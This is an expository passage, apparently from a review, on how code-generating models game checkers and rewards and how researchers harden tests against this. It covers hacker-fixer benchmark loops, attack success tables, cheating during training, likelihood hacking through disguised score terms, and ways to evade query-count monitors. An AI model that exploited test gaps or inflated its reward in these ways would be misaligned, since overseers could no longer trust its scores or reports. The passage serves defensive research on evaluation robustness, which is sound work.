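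One person with several accounts can weaken the Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Many copies of a code generator that share what they learn would cause the same problem if each had its own Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest using one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard, so that the method doesn't depend on who submitted what.

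For code generation, the Ladder suits a developer who repeatedly scores new versions of a model or prompt on a hidden set of tasks. It can't protect the verdict on a single program, because that isn't an average over many examples. It also prevents overfitting only to the particular examples in the hidden set. If the hidden check misses the same kind of fault on every task, the score will be too high even though the Ladder reports it accurately.

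### Limits on attempts and signs of probing

A cap on attempts limits every kind of leak. It also cuts off genuine repairs, but the loss may be small. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs model-written Python under restrictions and explains each rejection to the model. The model repaired 90.2% of the programs in fewer than two retries, and 8% took more than ten. A cap of three attempts would have allowed most of these repairs. Typical evasions in Rashid and Such's study took dozens of queries, so a cap of three would have stopped most of them, while a cap of several hundred would have stopped very few.

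A cap on each task does much less when the checker's verdicts train the model, because what it learns carries over to later tasks.

An operator can also watch for sequences of submissions that look like probing, such as a long run of slightly different versions of one file. Rashid and Such give some evidence that relying on a query count can fail. One of the defences they tested replaced its models after a set number of queries, and they estimated that number from outside, at about 1,000. An attacker who knows the limit can stay below it, and most of their attacks needed far fewer queries anyway. They didn't test monitors that compare the content of the queries.

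In code generation, a legitimate repair loop also submits a series of slightly different versions of one program, so a monitor that flagged this pattern would flag normal use too.

### Finding the gaps first

A developer can instead look for the checker's gaps and close them before an optimizer finds them. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated this for benchmarks that run the submitted work. They first asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks without seeing the tests, and the models found ways to cheat on 16%. Many of these tasks had several independent weaknesses, so fixing one would have left others.

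Their loop has three roles:

- A hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task, with up to three attempts per round.
- A fixer changes the tests so that they reject the successful exploit.
- A solver attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver passes.

The loop stopped after ten rounds or when the hacker failed. Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, played both hacker and fixer. To make up for this weakness, the hacker could read the test code, unlike the attackers in the final evaluation. Fixers working on different tasks also shared their repairs to common code.

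KernelBench tasks call for code for graphics processors and reward speed. For the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate of attacks based on publicly reported exploits fell from 62% to 0%, and the rate for attacks it devised itself fell from 76% to 0%. The rate for attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 61% to 0%. Zhong and colleagues measured this on one task, though all 100 tasks in the set share the same test code. They generated the attacks only once and scored the same submissions against each version of the tests. The results therefore show that the loop blocked the methods these attacks used, but not how well an attacker would do after seeing its attempts fail.

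The repairs also made the tests too strict. The final version rejected every honest solution from both models. The fixer, itself a code-generating optimizer, had blocked a standard loading method. The check on its repairs was too narrow to catch this, because on KernelBench a fixed reference solution stood in for the solver and never used that method. After a model relaxed two of the restrictions, the tests accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, about the same as before hardening, and still no attack succeeded.

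Results were weaker on Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, where a language model did serve as the solver. Across 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 50% to 39% for known exploits and from 39% to 17% for Gemini's own attacks. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. Changing the tests can't fix some tasks. For example, if a task requires the agent to overwrite a file securely and the tests can only check that the file is gone, no test can verify that the agent did it properly.

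### What attackers gain by reading the checker

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) followed up with *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved the tests to a separate environment that receives only the agent's finished output. They then ran a stricter loop, in which each repair had to pass a review, accept a stored set of legitimate solutions and let a fresh solver complete the task. GPT-5.6-Luna hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and three stronger models then attacked them. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

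| Attacker | Tests unseen, before | Tests unseen, after | Tests readable, before | Tests readable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 7.8% | 82.4% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 12.1% | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 8.2% | 83.3% | 40.2% |

Honest success rates stayed within about two points of their original levels, so the extra checks on each repair seem to have prevented losses like those in the earlier study.

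After hardening, attackers who could read the tests succeeded about five or six times as often as those who couldn't, compared with 1.4 to 3.6 times as often before. The hardened tests had fewer gaps, but the remaining ones were much easier to find with the test code than without it. This is strong evidence that detailed knowledge of a flawed checker helps an attacker. But these models had instructions to cheat and could read all the test code, whereas a static checker's finding reveals one rule at a time to a generator that usually has no such instructions.

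Repeated rounds of repair also stopped more attacks than a single repair. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated tests and then repaired the tests against all of them at once. When Claude Opus 5 could read the tests, its attacks still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts if the single repair had to pass the loop's checks, and in 72.5% if it didn't, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Without those checks, the single repair also cut the model's honest success rate to 83.0%.

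Xiaomi used a similar process before training its own models, as *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes. An agent looked for ways to cheat in the training environments, developers removed the ones it found, and the agent tried again. Later rounds kept exposing new weaknesses, and the process ended only when the agent could find no successful exploit in any environment. During training, Xiaomi also audited the attempts and set the reward to zero for code-agent attempts that a grading model had confirmed as cheating.

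Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both models, but each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 per step. The figure also leaves out any cheating the grader missed, and there was no comparison run without the defences to show how much they helped.

All three projects hardened environments or tests that run the agent's work. The same idea could apply to a static checker, but someone would still need an independent oracle to confirm that a program the checker accepted was unsafe.

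### When the reason can't help evasion

Searching a checker for gaps can't prove that none are left. A sound checker never accepts a program with the fault it tests for, so its rejection message can safely include the rule, the line of code and the full reasoning. Any accepted program that the message helps the optimizer find will be free of that fault.

The drawback is the false alarms and undecided cases that follow from Rice's theorem. Designers can keep these to a tolerable level by restricting the language to simple forms for which the property is easy to prove.

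Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, did this for probabilistic programs. Such a program describes how data might have arisen and reports how probable the actual data are under that description. A model training to write these programs gets a higher reward when its program reports a higher probability.

Three coin tosses have eight possible results, and the probabilities that an honest program gives them add up to 1. A program that simply doubles every probability gets a higher reward without predicting anything better, but its probabilities add up to 2. Karwowski and colleagues call it likelihood hacking when the total is anything other than 1. Their restricted language rules this out with three conditions:

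- The program has to use each data point exactly once as an observation, scored against a proper probability distribution, and can't use it for anything else before that.
- It can't add arbitrary amounts to its score.
- It can't add two distributions together in a way that makes the total exceed 1.

They proved that every program in this language has a total of exactly 1. Each data point contributes one probability, conditional on the data points before it, and the products of these probabilities add up to 1 over all possible data. The average reward on new data therefore equals a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the program's predictions are from the true distribution, so an optimizer can raise its average reward only by predicting better.

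### Training with and without the restriction

To see what happens without the restriction, Karwowski and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters to write programs in PyMC, a widely used Python library, and gave it only a score, with no explanation. In both training runs, programs with the wrong total had appeared by step 5, when the researchers first checked a small sample. Across the two runs, 4.6% and 3.6% of valid programs contained a term that added directly to the score, whereas fewer than 1% of programs from untrained models had any exploit. Some of these terms had harmless-sounding names such as "regularisation". Only 64 and 42 programs got a reward that no legitimate program could reach, so the exploits appeared early but didn't become dominant in runs of fewer than 30 steps.

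The tests of the safeguards are much more limited than the theorem. A checker for PyMC rejected all 20 exploits in a hand-picked set and accepted one honest program. Nearly all the exploits were of one kind. The checker also can't catch every exploit, because Python programs can alter their own components while they run.

SafeStan, a checker for the more restrictive language Stan, follows the theorem more closely. Karwowski and colleagues used a lighter version during 12 steps of training on PyMC programs, which they first translated to Stan. Of the 4,550 programs that ran, it penalized eight, five of them only because a comment mentioned the forbidden construct. The full check was off, so the experiment shows that this kind of checker can run during training, but not that the guarantee holds under long optimization.

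### Lists of permitted operations

STELP restricts ordinary Python more simply, by turning each program into a syntax tree and comparing it with a list of the language features, functions and packages that the operator permits. It then executes the program one statement at a time, with time limits and other controls. Because STELP blocks anything not on the list, an oversight in the list usually leads to a false alarm, rather than to an accepted error as it would with a list of forbidden calls.

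Shinde and colleagues tested this on 634 short programs, made by adding faults to an existing set of coding problems. STELP blocked all 470 unsafe programs and allowed 98.1% of the 164 safe ones. CodeShield, Meta's pattern-matching static checker, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones. But Shinde and colleagues had built STELP's list from the minimum permissions that the test's safe programs needed, then tuned it slightly. The result shows how well a list can work when the operator knows in advance what the programs have to do. On unfamiliar tasks, STELP would probably block more safe programs or need a longer list.

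There is also no proof that STELP's list excludes every unsafe program, so the argument for giving detailed reasons only partly applies. The 90.2% repair rate apparently counts programs that STELP later accepted, and Shinde and colleagues report no separate test of whether those programs were secure.

### What a guarantee leaves out

A guarantee covers only the property that someone wrote down. A probabilistic program whose total probability is 1 can still model the data poorly, and LeanGuard's approvals could satisfy its formal rules but break a company's full written policy. A detailed rejection reason can therefore still do harm by leading the optimizer to accepted programs that have some other fault.

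The checker's own code can also contain errors, as the prover's did in the steel-mill study, and an optimizer could learn to exploit them like any other blind spot. Karwowski and colleagues point out that their conditions don't prevent numerical overflow, which happens when a number becomes too large for the computer to represent. The system that estimates the probabilities could also make errors that inflate the reward.

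The restrictions also exclude some useful programs. Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 Stan models from public sources and had a language model try to translate each into SafeStan. About 62% worked unchanged or with minor edits, which the researchers confirmed by running both versions. They estimate that this would rise to 79.5% if they replaced priors that don't add up to 1 with very broad ones that do, and added a built-in way to mix distributions. Many of the remaining models compute probabilities in specialised ways that SafeStan has no safe equivalent for.

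An operator can allow some of these programs by expanding what the checker permits. Each addition to a sound language requires a new proof that the property still holds, while each addition to a list like STELP's requires someone to judge whether the new function could do harm in combination with those already there.
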